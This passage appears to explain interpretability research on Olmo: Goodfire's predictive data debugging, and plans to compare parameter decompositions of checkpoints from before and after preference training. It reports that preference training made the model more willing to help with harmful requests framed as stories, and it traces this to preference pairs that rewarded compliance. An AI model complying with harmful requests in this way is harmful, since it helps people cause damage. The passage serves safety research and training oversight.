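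Preference training made Olmo more capable in general but also more willing to help with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to training pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged the model to comply and the rejected answer discouraged it. The researchers could then alter the data and test whether the problem shrank while the other improvements remained.

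They also found changes that nobody would have thought to test for. For example, preference training had made Olmo more willing to fulfill a group of requests for fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, which kills the fish. Goodfire's method predicts effects like these from the preference data before a full training run.

This method, predictive data debugging, is separate from parameter decomposition, but the same materials would be useful for both. With the original training data, researchers could run VPD or tPD without substitute text. With checkpoints from before and after preference training, they could look for the subcomponents that changed. They could then remove those changes from the weights and see whether the model became less willing to comply with harmful requests.

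Comparing separate decompositions of two checkpoints could easily mislead, because VPD runs agree only partly even on the same model. Two independent decompositions could differ greatly even if training had changed the model very little. Starting the second decomposition from the results of the first might reduce the problem. Researchers could try this on Olmo before anyone attempts it at OpenAI, where Goodfire's task is to monitor and debug training runs.
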